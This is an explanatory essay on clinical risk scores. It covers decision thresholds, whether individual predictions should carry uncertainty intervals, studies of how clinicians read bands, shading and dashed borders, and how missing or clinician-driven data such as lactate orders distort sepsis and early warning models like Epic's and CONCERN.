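Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) describes two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and base treatment on the result.

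The lactate example gives a rough estimate of these thresholds. Lactate is raised in 6 of the 12 men who deteriorate and in 19 of the 88 who do not. If the test works equally well in men at other levels of risk, and has no cost or risk itself, the two thresholds are about 5% and 15%. A man whose risk starts below 5% would stay under 10% even with a raised lactate, and one who starts above 15% would stay over 10% even with a normal lactate. Any cost or risk from the test brings the thresholds closer together.

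The 71-year-old woman's score of 9% would not justify a call to the rapid response team at a 10% threshold, but a new set of vital signs could raise it above the threshold. Waiting for the four o'clock score is another way to get more information. It requires no work from the nurse, but the patient could get worse during that hour, and the new score will add little information if no one has taken a measurement in the meantime.

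### When the displayed average is wrong

The threshold rule should use the mean of the patient's uncertainty distribution, which may not be the risk shown on the screen. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a biopsy for prostate cancer if his risk were 5% or more. The fitted formula, which uses only the best estimate of each predictor's weight, gives a risk of 5.1%, which favours the biopsy. The mean of his full uncertainty distribution, calculated by bootstrapping, is 4.7%, which favours no biopsy. Such reversals mostly affect patients whose risk is close to a threshold and whose distribution is lopsided.

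The score on a ward display can be off by more than that. If the software fills in a normal lactate, the man's score drops from 12% to 8%, and the clinician wrongly does nothing. Poor calibration can cause the same error for whole groups of patients. In the breast cancer example, a doctor using a 22% threshold would have wrongly left women with a predicted risk of 20% untreated, because their actual risk was higher. The developers would have had to recalibrate the model, since showing a range around the 20% would not have corrected the error.

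For a patient unlike those in the training data, there may be no trustworthy average. *Effective sample size* (2023) proposes showing how much relevant data supports a prediction by converting its standard error into roughly a "number of patients like you". A simple version divides p(1 − p), where p is the predicted risk, by the square of the standard error. A 12% risk with a standard error of 3 percentage points is about as precise as a rate observed in 117 similar patients. With a standard error of 10 points, the number is 11. Barreñada and colleagues suggest that a system could decline to predict when the effective sample size is below 10.

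*Effective sample size* points out that patients of a rare type could benefit most from personal estimates but usually get the least certain ones. The paper's measure covers only the uncertainty from limited training data and assumes that the model has the right form, so it can mislead clinicians treating a pregnant woman if the training data include no pregnant women. They then have to rely on examining her and on rules written for pregnancy.

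Clinicians may also have information that the model lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, tested this with emergency patients who had acute bleeding in the stomach or gut. A standard risk score for these patients uses nine inputs. Alur and colleagues paired patients with similar inputs and randomly swapped the physicians' decisions to admit or discharge within each pair. The real decisions fitted the patients' outcomes better than the swapped ones, which suggests that the physicians used information beyond the nine inputs. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) studies the same task and again finds signs that physicians could tell higher-risk from lower-risk patients among those with the same score.

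The score was nevertheless arguably more accurate than the physicians. People can know something extra and still combine it poorly with the information everyone has. These results support adjusting a score for a specific observation that the model leaves out much more than they support overruling it on a general impression.

How much to adjust the risk depends on the observation. Suppose a nurse notices that the man's skin is mottled. If, among men with the same recorded data, mottling is three times as common in those who go on to deteriorate as in those who don't, his odds rise from 12:88 to 36:88, a risk of 29%. That is well above the 10% threshold, and probably above the level at which a lactate result could change the decision to call for help.

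### Should individual risks carry intervals?

The sides in this dispute disagree less than they seem to. Riley and colleagues want developers to provide intervals, but they accept that a single estimate can guide the decision. They list five reasons for including an interval. It provides a fuller picture of the estimate, helps hospitals decide whether to use a model, helps reviewers and regulators appraise the model, can reveal that the model is less reliable for some groups, and gives doctors an answer when patients ask them how sure they are.

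Most of these reasons concern judging a model, where the case for intervals is strong. Riley and colleagues cite a model that predicted which cancer patients would need acute care after starting chemotherapy. Its estimates were more uncertain for Black patients than for other groups, which single percentages would not have shown.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues calculate how much benefit is lost because a model is uncertain. They built a model from 1,000 heart-attack patients, chosen at random from the records that Riley, Pate and colleagues also used, and measured its net benefit at the 2% threshold. Net benefit is the number of treated patients who would have died without treatment, minus 1/49 for each patient treated needlessly.

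Treating everybody had a net benefit of 478 per 10,000 patients, and using the model had a net benefit of 484. A model with the same candidate predictors and the correct weights would be expected to reach 489. The expected loss from not having the correct weights was therefore 5 per 10,000, which is called the expected value of perfect information. This loss was almost as large as the model's gain of 6 over treating everybody, and Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest treating a loss of that relative size as a sign of substantial uncertainty and potential for harm. With all 40,830 patients, the loss was below 0.1 per 10,000.

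This calculation helps developers decide whether to collect more data before testing the model elsewhere. It does not include the value of unmeasured predictors or the effect of moving the model to a different population. Developers can account for missing measurements by imputing them again in each bootstrap round.

Opponents of confidence intervals have the better argument when a clinician is choosing whether to act now. Gerds and Kattan, in their textbook *Medical Risk Prediction Models* (2021), say that confidence intervals around predicted risks are of limited use mainly because they are hard to interpret. Under the threshold rule, even a clinician who interprets the interval perfectly should make the same choice without it. The interval may also be far too narrow, because it usually leaves out the uncertainty from modelling choices and hospital differences that Barreñada and colleagues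 measured.

Riley and colleagues are right that a single number is not enough when the clinician can order a test or reassess the patient sooner. They suggest calculating how much of a patient's distribution lies on each side of the threshold. If the split is inconclusive, such as 60% below and 40% above, the clinician might look for more information. The split is a reasonable prompt to investigate, but it is a poor guide to whether to act. For the man with no lactate result, 75% of the distribution is below the threshold and 25% above, yet a clinician who cannot test him should act. The split also doesn't show whether any available test would settle the matter. A display reading "Lactate not measured: 8% if normal, 24% if raised" would be more useful to ward staff than an interval that mixes the missing test with disagreement between models.

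Patients differ in whether they want to know how uncertain a risk estimate is. A member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, told Riley and colleagues about a consultant who gave the family a "70% chance of survival". This person thought that knowing the interval around that figure might have led to different treatment and would have left the family better informed, but accepted that others would rather not know. *Effective sample size* cites research suggesting that intervals have little effect on how patients perceive their risk and can make them more worried.

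The same interval can also lead different patients to different decisions. Riley and colleagues imagine an estimated prostate cancer risk of 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. An 85-year-old with several other illnesses might reasonably decide against a biopsy and think no more about it. A healthy 40-year-old, who could gain decades from early treatment, might ask for another test before deciding.

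## How clinicians read intervals, bands and shading

A range around a risk score is useful only to a clinician who reads it correctly, and researchers have rarely tested whether hospital staff do. In the study closest to an early warning display, *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2021) interviewed five cardiac critical care clinicians at a children's hospital about three ways of drawing the uncertainty in a risk score.

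### Three sketches of a cardiac arrest score

The score was a patient's chance of cardiac arrest in the next 10 minutes. The model, which was not yet in clinical use, recalculated it continuously from bedside monitor readings of heart rate, breathing rate, pulse rate, blood oxygen, arterial blood pressure and the variation in the time between heartbeats. Staff in a critical care unit can see most of these readings themselves, so they can check the score against its inputs more easily than ward staff can.

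Four of the five clinicians had worked with patients for more than ten years. Their self-rated experience with model uncertainty ranged from none to expert. In interviews of 30 to 40 minutes, they first described their rounds, the information they monitor and any occasion when they had disregarded a prediction. They then imagined a patient whose score's uncertainty rose and fell. Interviewers asked, among other things, how they would respond if the score jumped while its uncertainty was large. The clinicians then thought aloud as they looked at the sketches.

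Each sketch showed the risk as a line over time, once with low uncertainty and once with high. One put a band around the line, a common way to show a confidence interval. Another varied the size of the line so that stretches of low uncertainty stood out. The last faded the line's colour where uncertainty was high.

Earlier research on charts guided these choices. It had found that people read error bars slowly and inaccurately, that size helps them find the certain points in a chart, and that colour helps them find the uncertain ones. People also tend to discount uncertainty when a chart emphasises the average, and Harrigan and colleagues used the band partly to see whether clinicians would do the same. They meant the sketches to start a discussion rather than to identify the best design. They drew them roughly because people criticise a rough drawing more freely, and left the scales off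 the axes so they could ask the clinicians which scale would be relevant.

The interviews covered how credible the clinicians found a display (trust) and whether it could inform a decision, such as checking on the patient more often (actionability).

### What the researchers expected and what they heard

Harrigan and colleagues registered their predictions before the interviews, so they could not adjust them unnoticed to fit the answers, and several predictions were wrong.

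| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Clinicians will not mention sparse data as a source of uncertainty | All five mentioned it, as well as model uncertainty |
| They will value scores with low uncertainty highly | Seeing the uncertainty raised their trust in a score, but they would respond to a rising score however uncertain it was |
| The rate of change will not matter for their trust in a score | All five would reassess the patient after any rise, sudden or gradual |
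| They will want to look up the measurements behind the score | All five wanted to know which data had changed the risk and its uncertainty |
| They will prefer the line that varies in size | All five initially preferred the band |
| They will find the fading line unfamiliar | Two called it unintuitive, and two said this of the line that varies in size |
| They will mistrust values shown by the fading line | All five did |

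The clinicians liked the band best because it showed them "what the value is and what the error is", but it encouraged them least to think about uncertainty. When they discussed how each sketch might affect their plans for a patient, the band mainly led them to talk about the score alone, while the line that varied in size led all five to discuss how the score related to its changing uncertainty.

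The varying line may have prompted more discussion because it shows the uncertainty through its size, whereas a reader can follow the line in the middle of a band and ignore the rest. It may also have been unfamiliar, so that people had to talk about it before they could make sense of it. If so, the effect might disappear after a week on the unit. The interviews aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

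The fading line reminded the clinicians of a faulty monitor. Harrigan and colleagues had expected mistrust for a different reason, that colour is less noticeable than size or position. In a critical care unit, a fading display already suggests an equipment fault, so clinicians may read it that way even when a new display uses fading to mean something else.

Seeing the uncertainty did not change how much the clinicians trusted the trend or how actionable they found the information. One of them said that if the predicted risk was rising, "you'd still check in more frequently", no matter how little you trusted the output. This fits the threshold rule, since checking on a patient takes little effort. It fits less well with the paper's conclusion that actionability is inseparable from how trustworthy the display seems. That link may be strong for decisions to give a drug or start a procedure,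 but the answers about rising risk mostly concerned checking on the patient.

### Wanting to know the source

The clinicians most wanted to know where the uncertainty came from. All five said that gaps in the data are common and that they already allow for them. Four said they were less inclined to consider a model's output when they knew of a problem with data collection, such as a monitor lead that had fallen off or too short a period of monitoring.

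The five clinicians had little trust in model predictions, even when the uncertainty was small, because they thought models lacked "clinical acumen". Three described relying on a gut feeling that combined laboratory results, vital signs, and the patient's colour and sweating. But four of the five followed the trend in predictions to help them understand a patient's condition. One said they would look at a continuous display "every time I walk by".

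Harrigan and colleagues recommend showing the trend, to put the current score in context, and clearly displaying each source of uncertainty and how much it contributes. They add that good calibration would not meet this need, because it does not show which measurements contributed to an error. This advice is sensible and fits the earlier argument that uncertainty matters most when someone can act on it, as when a nurse can reattach a lead.

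They also suggest that a trustworthy model is uncertain when the clinician is. This is a poor standard, because a model is most useful when it is justifiably confident about a patient who puzzles the staff, or when it raises doubts about one who seems straightforward.

### How much five interviews can show

All five clinicians agreed on many points, but five people are weak evidence about clinicians in general. Even in a random sample, agreement by five out of five would be compatible with as few as 48% of all clinicians agreeing, at the 95% confidence level. Harrigan and colleagues used a convenience sample of collaborators at one hospital who had already come across its machine-learning projects. They planned further sessions with nurses, who may see these displays differently.

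The interviews recorded only what clinicians said they would do. The sketches had no scales, so nobody had to read a value from them, and the study provides no evidence on how often clinicians misread a band. It does show that designers can't assume experienced staff think of uncertainty only as model error. It also suggests that clinicians' favourite display may not be the one that makes them consider uncertainty, though a larger experiment would need to test this.

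Larger groups of health professionals have also said they want to know about uncertainty. In a survey reported in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, more than 87% of participants said it was important to know how much each input contributed. Knowing the model's uncertainty drew the most "strongly agree" answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study, six participants raised the level of certainty or the potential for bias, and one doctor asked for "shades of confidence", perhaps with confidence intervals.

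Hospital staff who ask for intervals may still misread them. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype for planning staff rotas with nurses and shift planners. It forecast how much care a ward's patients would need and how many staff would be absent over the next 30 days, with a 95% prediction interval around each forecast. Participants thought aloud while wearing eye-tracking glasses. They frequently misinterpreted the intervals, and seeing the uncertainty made them less confident in their decisions.

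A planner should be less confident when a forecast is vague, so lower confidence is not necessarily a bad result. The misreadings are more worrying. An interval is arguably easier to interpret in a staffing forecast than in a risk score, because the planner eventually learns how many nurses were absent and can compare that number with the interval. A patient's outcome never shows whether the true risk was between 8% and 24%.

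### The HEART interface

The most developed hospital design comes from the HEART project at Maine Medical Center, where about 1,200 adults have heart surgery each year. *Predictive Analytics in Cardiothoracic Care* (Mazhude, Kramer and colleagues, 2024) describes the plan. Surgeons' standard calculators use only information from before the operation. HEART is meant to add data from during and after it, with more than 200 variables per patient, and to predict 11 outcomes in real time, including stroke, kidney failure, prolonged ventilation and death.

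Nourani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) designed the display in *The HEART Interface* with clinical and AI experts over 16 months. Staff in the cardiothoracic intensive care unit face alarm fatigue, high turnover and more data than they can take in. Missing data can also make the risk scores very uncertain. The researchers responded with one view for the whole unit and another for each patient.

The unit-wide view uses coloured badges for predicted complications: red for high risk, orange for moderate to high, yellow for moderate and light blue for minimal. It normally hides minimal risks. If a patient has no moderate or high risks, it shows a label indicating that no adverse events are predicted. It also shows the badge for a minimal risk if the estimate is uncertain enough that the risk might be moderate. This is cautious, but it probably also gives more badges to patients with more missing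 data.

The single-patient view has a horizontal bar for each complication. In one example, the estimated risk of stroke is 45%, marked by a dot with a line through it for the confidence interval. The bar's colour indicates the risk level, and a dashed border means the interval extends into another level. A scale from 0 to 100 shows where the levels begin and end.

The dashed border shows only whether the risk level is in doubt, so staff don't have to judge the width of an interval at a glance. But risk levels are not decision thresholds. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives the example of an interval from 30% to 95%, which would probably get a dashed border even if staff would do the same at both ends. A narrower interval that stayed within one level would get no dashed border, even if it crossed the threshold for a particular treatment.

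The border alone does not show whether the uncertainty comes from a missing blood test or from too few similar patients in the training data.

Nourani and colleagues then tried the interface in a walkthrough with experts. A walkthrough can find confusing features before a hospital installs a system. A test of comprehension and decisions would be needed to find out whether staff read the intervals correctly, or treat patients differently when they see a dashed border.

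### Shading in Alzheimer's predictions

Two recent studies compare visual forms more directly, though neither concerns hospital bedside care. *Shades of Uncertainty* (Reyes, Massoumi and colleagues, 2026) used predictions of whether a person would develop Alzheimer's disease over two years. Each prediction appeared as a small picture, with green for normal cognition, blue for mild impairment and red for Alzheimer's disease. In one version, a black marker at the edge signalled high uncertainty. The other version kept the marker and also used duller colours where the prediction was less certain.

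The first group was 37 people, mostly graduate students, who knew little about Alzheimer's disease. They looked at 12 predictions, judged whether and when each patient's condition would change, and rated their confidence and trust on 10-point scales. With the marker alone, they trusted the predictions more (7.2 on average, against 6.2 with shading) and were more confident in their own judgements (8.7 against 6.8). Yet when they rated each format as a whole, they scored shading higher for reliability (6.9, against 4.9 for the marker alone). Some found the shaded pictures blurred or vague, which may explain why they felt less sure with them.

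The confidence figures may be wrong, because the paper gives the same two averages, 8.70 and 6.83, for a separate comparison between participants who received more information about the model and those who received less. This could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely.

The second group was 10 experts in neurology, brain imaging and dementia research. They too were more confident with the marker, but they trusted the shaded predictions more when uncertainty was high. Their overall ratings strongly favoured shading, for example by 8.4 to 1.6 for technical competence. But in all four categories the two averages add up to exactly 10 and have the same standard deviation, as would happen if each expert had made a single choice on a scale running from one format to the other. The ratings are therefore safer to read as a preference for shading than as a measure of how much the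 experts trusted either format.

The experts saw each patient twice, once in each format, without being told that the patients were repeated. They changed their judgement in 23 of 66 comparisons, or 35%, although ten experts and six patients should give only 60 comparisons. Reyes and colleagues attribute the changes to the format. But no expert saw the same patient twice in the same format, so we can't tell how often they would have changed their judgement anyway. The changes were also about as common when uncertainty was low as when it was high.

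Reyes and colleagues warn that a simple marker may cause overconfidence. This is plausible, but they did not report whether participants' judgements were correct, so readers can't tell whether high confidence was overconfidence. One expert made a more basic objection to both formats: "Uncertainty is not a proof of validity". The expert would have trusted the predictions more if the model had been tested on outside data.

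### Nurses and interval plots

Ugwu and colleagues made the other comparison, using a home monitoring system they built to detect urinary tract infections in older people from motion sensors. They showed 42 nurses three kinds of plot: a single prediction, a simple interval based on the spread of an ensemble, and their own conformal interval. The nurses rated each plot on a seven-point scale for clarity, trustworthiness, the confidence it gave them in supporting a diagnosis, its potential influence on their decisions, its usefulness in talking to patients or caregivers, and its fit with their work.

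Ratings were split for the single prediction, mostly negative for the simple interval, and mostly positive for the conformal interval. Ugwu and colleagues conclude that nurses find their intervals clear and useful.

But the intervals in the two plots differed in width as well as in method. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simple intervals averaged 0.60 wide and the conformal ones 0.20. An interval that covers more than half the scale gives very little information, however it was calculated. One nurse wrote that they would be more inclined to use the tool "if the confidence range was smaller". The nurses may simply have preferred narrow intervals, so a fair test of the method would need intervals of equal width.

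A preference for narrow intervals could also mislead. When the two methods gave a definite answer, they were right about equally often (71% for the simple intervals and 72% for the conformal ones), but the conformal method gave definite answers on many more days and detected more of the infections. A developer could make any interval narrower by underestimating the uncertainty, and nurses who judged intervals by their width might prefer the narrower one.

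The survey asked nurses whether the plots were clear but did not ask them what the plots meant. One nurse's comment suggests some confusion, because it asked for the indicator to be at the far left or right of the scale when the system was completely certain. On these plots, the position shows how likely an infection is, and the width shows how uncertain the prediction is. Other nurses asked which factors had led to the result and whether the system had a record of success. One suggested using the plot to decide whether to order a urine test, which is a good use for an uncertain prediction because the test is cheap and can show whether the patient has an infection.

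### The errors each form invites

No study has compared all the common ways of showing uncertainty on a hospital ward. Riley and colleagues want developers to provide intervals, but say researchers still need to find out how best to communicate them. The errors clinicians are likely to make are easier to see with one patient, the man whose lactate result is missing. There is a 75% chance that his risk is 8% and a 25% chance that it is 24%.

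**A number range**, such as "12% (8% to 24%)", is compact and exact, and it suits a clinician who wants to compare the ends of the range with a threshold. But a reader may assume that every value in the range is equally likely, and the rota study suggests that many nurses would need some training to interpret it.

**A band** plots the range over time, so it can show whether a score has become more or less certain since the morning. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) describes SepsisLab, a prototype that draws a grey band around past and predicted sepsis risk to convey relative risk rather than exact values. Clinicians are likely to make the mistake of following the central line and forgetting the band, as the five in Harrigan's study seemed to do.

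**Dots** can show uncertainty about either the outcome or the risk itself. A grid of 100 dots with 12 coloured in shows outcome uncertainty, meaning that 12 of 100 such men will deteriorate. Four dots on a risk scale, three at 8% and one at 24%, show uncertainty about the risk. A hurried reader could take the four dots for patients and conclude that one in four will deteriorate. *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (2026) cites earlier research which found that grids of small figures may suit older people and those less comfortable with numbers, but can also lead people to overestimate their risk. That evidence comes from patients, and clinicians may not make the same mistake.

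Colour is quick to see but has no natural scale. Clinicians may read a score faded to show uncertainty as a low risk or a broken sensor, especially if another display on the unit uses colour for severity. They may also mistake a gap in the model's training for a feature of the patient. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes this problem in coloured maps that mark areas of uncertainty on medical images. On a ward, a faded score for a pregnant woman might only mean that the training data included no pregnant women, but a nurse could conclude that the patient's condition was unusually hard to assess.

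**Words** are quick to read, but people interpret them differently. A label such as "moderate risk, low confidence" might lead one nurse to ignore the man's score and another to send blood for a lactate test. The label also doesn't show the cutoff for "moderate", so staff may mistake a developer's choice for a clinical judgement. But words can name the cause of the uncertainty, such as the missing lactate result, while a band or a shade of colour would need a label to do so.

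## How clinicians reason about missing data

A display that names a missing measurement doesn't show why it is missing, and the reason affects what the gap implies about the patient. Clinicians often know the reason, but the software may treat every gap alike. Harrigan and colleagues interviewed five clinicians, all of whom expected gaps and said they allowed for them.

### A loose sensor, an unordered test and a new arrival

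When an oxygen probe slips off a patient's finger, the gap in the readings usually has nothing to do with how ill the patient is. The last readings remain a fair guide for a short while, and a nurse can end the uncertainty by putting the probe back. Sometimes, though, a patient pulls the probe off because he has become confused, which can be a sign of deterioration.

When nobody has ordered a lactate test, a doctor may have examined the patient and seen no need for one. The missing result is mildly reassuring, as long as someone did assess the patient.

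A patient who reached the emergency department ten minutes ago has no lactate result only because there hasn't been time to get one, so its absence isn't reassuring. Until test results come back, the score is based only on the patient's age, history and first vital signs, and its uncertainty range should be wide.

Imputation can hide the reason a value is missing. If the software fills every gap with the average lactate, a patient who was not tested because he seemed well gets the same value as one who has just arrived. The average comes from patients who had the test, so it is probably too high for the first patient. It is far too low for the second if he is in septic shock. Developers can keep some of this information by adding inputs for whether each value was measured and how long ago.

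The method used to fill in missing values also affects which patients are flagged. In *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods using the records of 40,336 intensive care patients. On average, 72% of values were missing each hour, and 25 of the 26 laboratory tests were missing more than 90% of the time. They trained the same type of model on each version of the data and flagged the 10% of patients with the highest scores.

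Eight of the methods estimate a missing value from averages or from the patient's other measurements. In 22 of the 28 pairings of these methods, the two resulting models did not differ significantly in how well they separated patients with and without sepsis. Yet if each model in such a pair flagged ten patients in a 100-bed unit, the two lists would differ by one to three patients. Most of the disagreement concerned patients who never developed sepsis, so changing the method mainly changed which patients triggered false alarms.

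The ninth method carries the last measured value forward until a new one arrives. Its list of flagged patients would differ from any of the others by about four in ten. It also predicted sepsis slightly better, with an area under the curve of 0.816 against 0.786 to 0.804. Siddappa and colleagues suggest that doctors order tests when they are worried, so the last result tends to be abnormal and carrying it forward keeps a real warning sign in the score. They also point out that an old abnormal result could keep a score high after the patient has recovered. The septic patients whom only this method flagged tended to get their alerts late, which fits the second explanation. The study left out the two extra inputs to isolate the effect of the filled-in values, so a hospital that includes them might see less disagreement between the methods.

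### Tests as a sign of worry

Missing data are informative when knowing whether a value was recorded helps predict the outcome. In the dataset used in *Early Detection of Septic Shock Onset Using Interpretable Machine Learners*, 6,037 of 6,486 hospital encounters with septic shock had a lactate result (93%), compared with 25,352 of 43,332 encounters without septic shock (59%). Septic shock occurred in 19% of encounters with a lactate result, whatever its value, and in 2% of those without one. The last two percentages depend on how common septic shock is in the dataset, but a model trained on these data could learn a good deal from the presence of a lactate test alone.

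The pattern extends well beyond lactate. A 2018 study by Agniel and colleagues of 669,452 hospital patients treated each laboratory result as a measure of the patient's body and the timing of the test as a measure of how the hospital was caring for the patient. *Biases in electronic health record date*, a summary from New Zealand's college of general practitioners (RNZCGP), reports that whether a test was ordered was significantly associated with survival for 233 of 272 tests. For most tests, the timing (the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test) predicted three-year survival better than the result did.

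Hospital staff usually collect blood early in the morning, so that results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later. A sample taken at 3 a.m. therefore probably means that somebody was worried about the patient. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes how testing patterns misled researchers, who first attributed a daily rhythm in critically ill patients' glucose to the body clock. The rhythm turned out to be at least partly due to staff testing the sicker patients more often.

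Sicker patients have more data in their records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthetics. Those with severe, life-threatening illness had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients. A developer who discards patients with sparse records will therefore train the model mostly on the sickest patients.

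Informative missingness can still improve a model's predictions, because a doctor's decision to order a test draws on things the record may not contain, such as a change in the patient's colour or a relative's remark. Three-year survival is also a very different outcome from deterioration the same day, so findings about one may not apply to the other. But if a score rises because a clinician was worried enough to order a test, the rise gives that clinician no new information.

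### Sepsis scores before treatment begins

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known example of this problem. It recalculates every 20 minutes, and its inputs include antibiotics. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested it on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of which involved sepsis (*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, 2024).

Researchers usually test a sepsis model on the scores it gives before a patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. But doctors often act earlier, and in 85% of the stays with sepsis they had ordered a lactate test, a blood culture, antibiotics or fluids before then. Kamran and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only the scores from before the first of these orders. They measured performance by the area under the curve, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

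| Scores included | Area under the curve | Flagged stays that involved sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The model therefore did not help find patients whom doctors did not yet suspect of having sepsis. Jenna Wiens, the study's senior researcher, said in a news release that some of the model's data probably reflect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. A spokesperson for Epic told the outlet that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and published evidence that patients benefited.

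The Epic model's dependence on doctors' orders probably explains only part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47. Predicting sepsis earlier is also harder because less has happened to the patient and the record contains less. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the time of the first treatment order, compared with 79 on meeting the criteria. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its area under the curve fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. If earlier prediction also accounts for about 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop, the loss of clues from clinicians' own actions accounts for about 0.06. This division is rough because the two models differ in other ways.

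### CONCERN and the nurses' own concern

The CONCERN early warning score deliberately uses clinicians' worry, turning nurses' record-keeping into a green, yellow or red icon. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, colleagues rarely read the comments in which nurses record their concerns. On a paper chart, a nurse could circle a value in red or clip a coloured sheet to the front, but electronic records offer no equally visible way to flag a patient. CONCERN's developers wanted to make nurses' concerns visible to the whole team again.

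In a year-long trial covering 60,893 hospital encounters, Rossetti and colleagues randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use the system or continue with usual care. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients in the CONCERN units died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the usual-care units, a difference of one death for every 250 patients. The trial's headline figure is a 35.6% reduction in what Liu, in a summary for the website JournalFeed, describes as the instantaneous risk of death, meaning the risk at any given moment of the stay.

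Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* reports that stays were 11.2% shorter and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower, but the risk of an unanticipated transfer to intensive care was 24.9% higher. The trial protocol had listed such transfers among the outcomes the system was meant to reduce. Staff may have moved patients sooner because of the score, which would fit the lower mortality, but the totals can't confirm that earlier transfers caused it.

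The CONCERN trial is good evidence that showing the score to care teams helped patients. It is weaker evidence that the score gave care teams new information, because the trial compared CONCERN with usual care, not with a simpler way of telling physicians that a nurse is worried. Much of the benefit may have come from passing on concerns that nurses already had.

The system also depends on how thoroughly nurses keep records. On a badly staffed night, they may record fewer vital signs and comments for every patient, and a model that associates sparse notes with stable patients could then give scores that are too low. The icon would appear to describe the patient's condition even though the missing records were due to short staffing.

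### Mistaking an echo for a second opinion

A yellow icon can give one member of the team information that another already has. A physician who last saw the patient at eight in the morning may not know that the nurse has taken four sets of vital signs since lunch. If the nurse phones to say that she is worried and that the score has gone up, the physician hears two reasons for concern, though the score may have gone up only because her worry led her to take vital signs more often.

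Suppose a doctor examines a patient, puts the risk of septic shock at 8% and orders a lactate test to be safe. In the septic shock records above, a lactate result was about 1.6 times as common in encounters with septic shock as in those without. A model that had learned this pattern and started from the same 8% would multiply the odds by 1.6 as soon as the doctor ordered the test, before any result was available. The risk would rise to 12%, past a 10% threshold for calling the rapid response team. The doctor might take the rise as confirmation, even though it came only from their own decision to order the test.

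Real models use many inputs and may count results but not orders, so the size of the effect will vary. Clinicians can guard against it by checking what changed in the record and who caused the change. A rise in the score after a new creatinine result is evidence about the patient's kidneys, but a doctor should mostly ignore a rise that follows their own order for blood cultures. Clinicians can make this check with CONCERN's details screen, which lists the entries behind the score, but not with a display that shows only a number from 0 to 100.

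### Why six clinicians set aside a sepsis module

Complaints about late alerts led to SepsisLab, the prototype with a grey band around its sepsis risk. According to *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, its designers began by interviewing six clinicians at one hospital. One was an intensive care nurse, and the other five were physicians from emergency and internal medicine, one of whom also worked in intensive care. They had between 4 and 17 years of experience, and all had used Epic's sepsis module. In video interviews averaging 35 minutes, each described a recent sepsis case and the module's role in it.

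The clinicians thought the module was useless and made extra work. Their most common complaint was about timing. An emergency physician said that going strictly by the tool would leave the department "three to four hours behind" the staff's own diagnoses. As the Michigan results would suggest, two clinicians described the alert appearing soon after they had recorded sepsis and ordered antibiotics, when their orders were already in the record.

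The hospital required staff to respond to each alert even when treatment had already started. A nurse could silence an alert, but it would return in 15 or 30 minutes. The same emergency physician reported already being interrupted more than 20 times an hour and treated inaccurate alerts as background noise. The paper gives the module a sensitivity threshold of 13% and a false positive rate of 87%. These figures are confusing because a cutoff chosen to avoid missing cases should give high sensitivity. They make more sense if 13% of the alerts were correct.

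The clinicians also couldn't see why one patient scored higher than another. The module listed how much each factor contributed, but so deep in the interface that only one of the six knew about it. Most did not know what to do next when they saw a high or low score. One said a score of 10% or 90% might not change the decision, but a prompt to think about sepsis would. Several wanted help earlier in the process, especially with deciding which tests to order.

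The designers concluded that the module competed with physicians by predicting the diagnosis, and that it should have helped them gather information instead. The interviews support the second claim better than the first. Some physicians objected to software that seemed to make their decision for them, but they might have minded much less if it had given them an accurate warning three hours earlier.

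### How SepsisLab chooses a test

SepsisLab predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis within the next four hours, using a neural network designed for measurements taken at irregular intervals. It also lists up to five missing laboratory tests that would do most to narrow the grey band, and it chooses them roughly as follows:

1. Use Monte Carlo imputation, assuming that each missing value follows a bell curve, and take the standard deviation of the resulting risks as the current uncertainty.
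2. For one missing test, draw a possible result, hold it fixed, sample the other missing tests again, and calculate the standard deviation that remains. Repeat this for 500 possible results and average the answers.
3. Do the same for every missing test, and rank the tests by how much they would reduce the standard deviation.

For the man whose risk is 8% with a normal lactate and 24% with a raised one, the standard deviation of the risk is 6.9 percentage points before the test. Lactate is his only missing value, so measuring it would reduce the standard deviation to zero. Lactate would therefore be first on the list.

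A clinician can also click on a test to see how it might change the score, which adds a red line and band beside the current ones. One physician praised this feature, describing a patient whose score goes from 5 to 15 with the suggested result. But before the result is known, a clinician can't expect a test to raise the risk, because the estimates after each possible result have to average out to the current one, as the man's 8% and 24% do. A red line well above the current one can therefore show only one of the possible results. The feature needs careful explanation because a hurried reader could mistake that line for a forecast.

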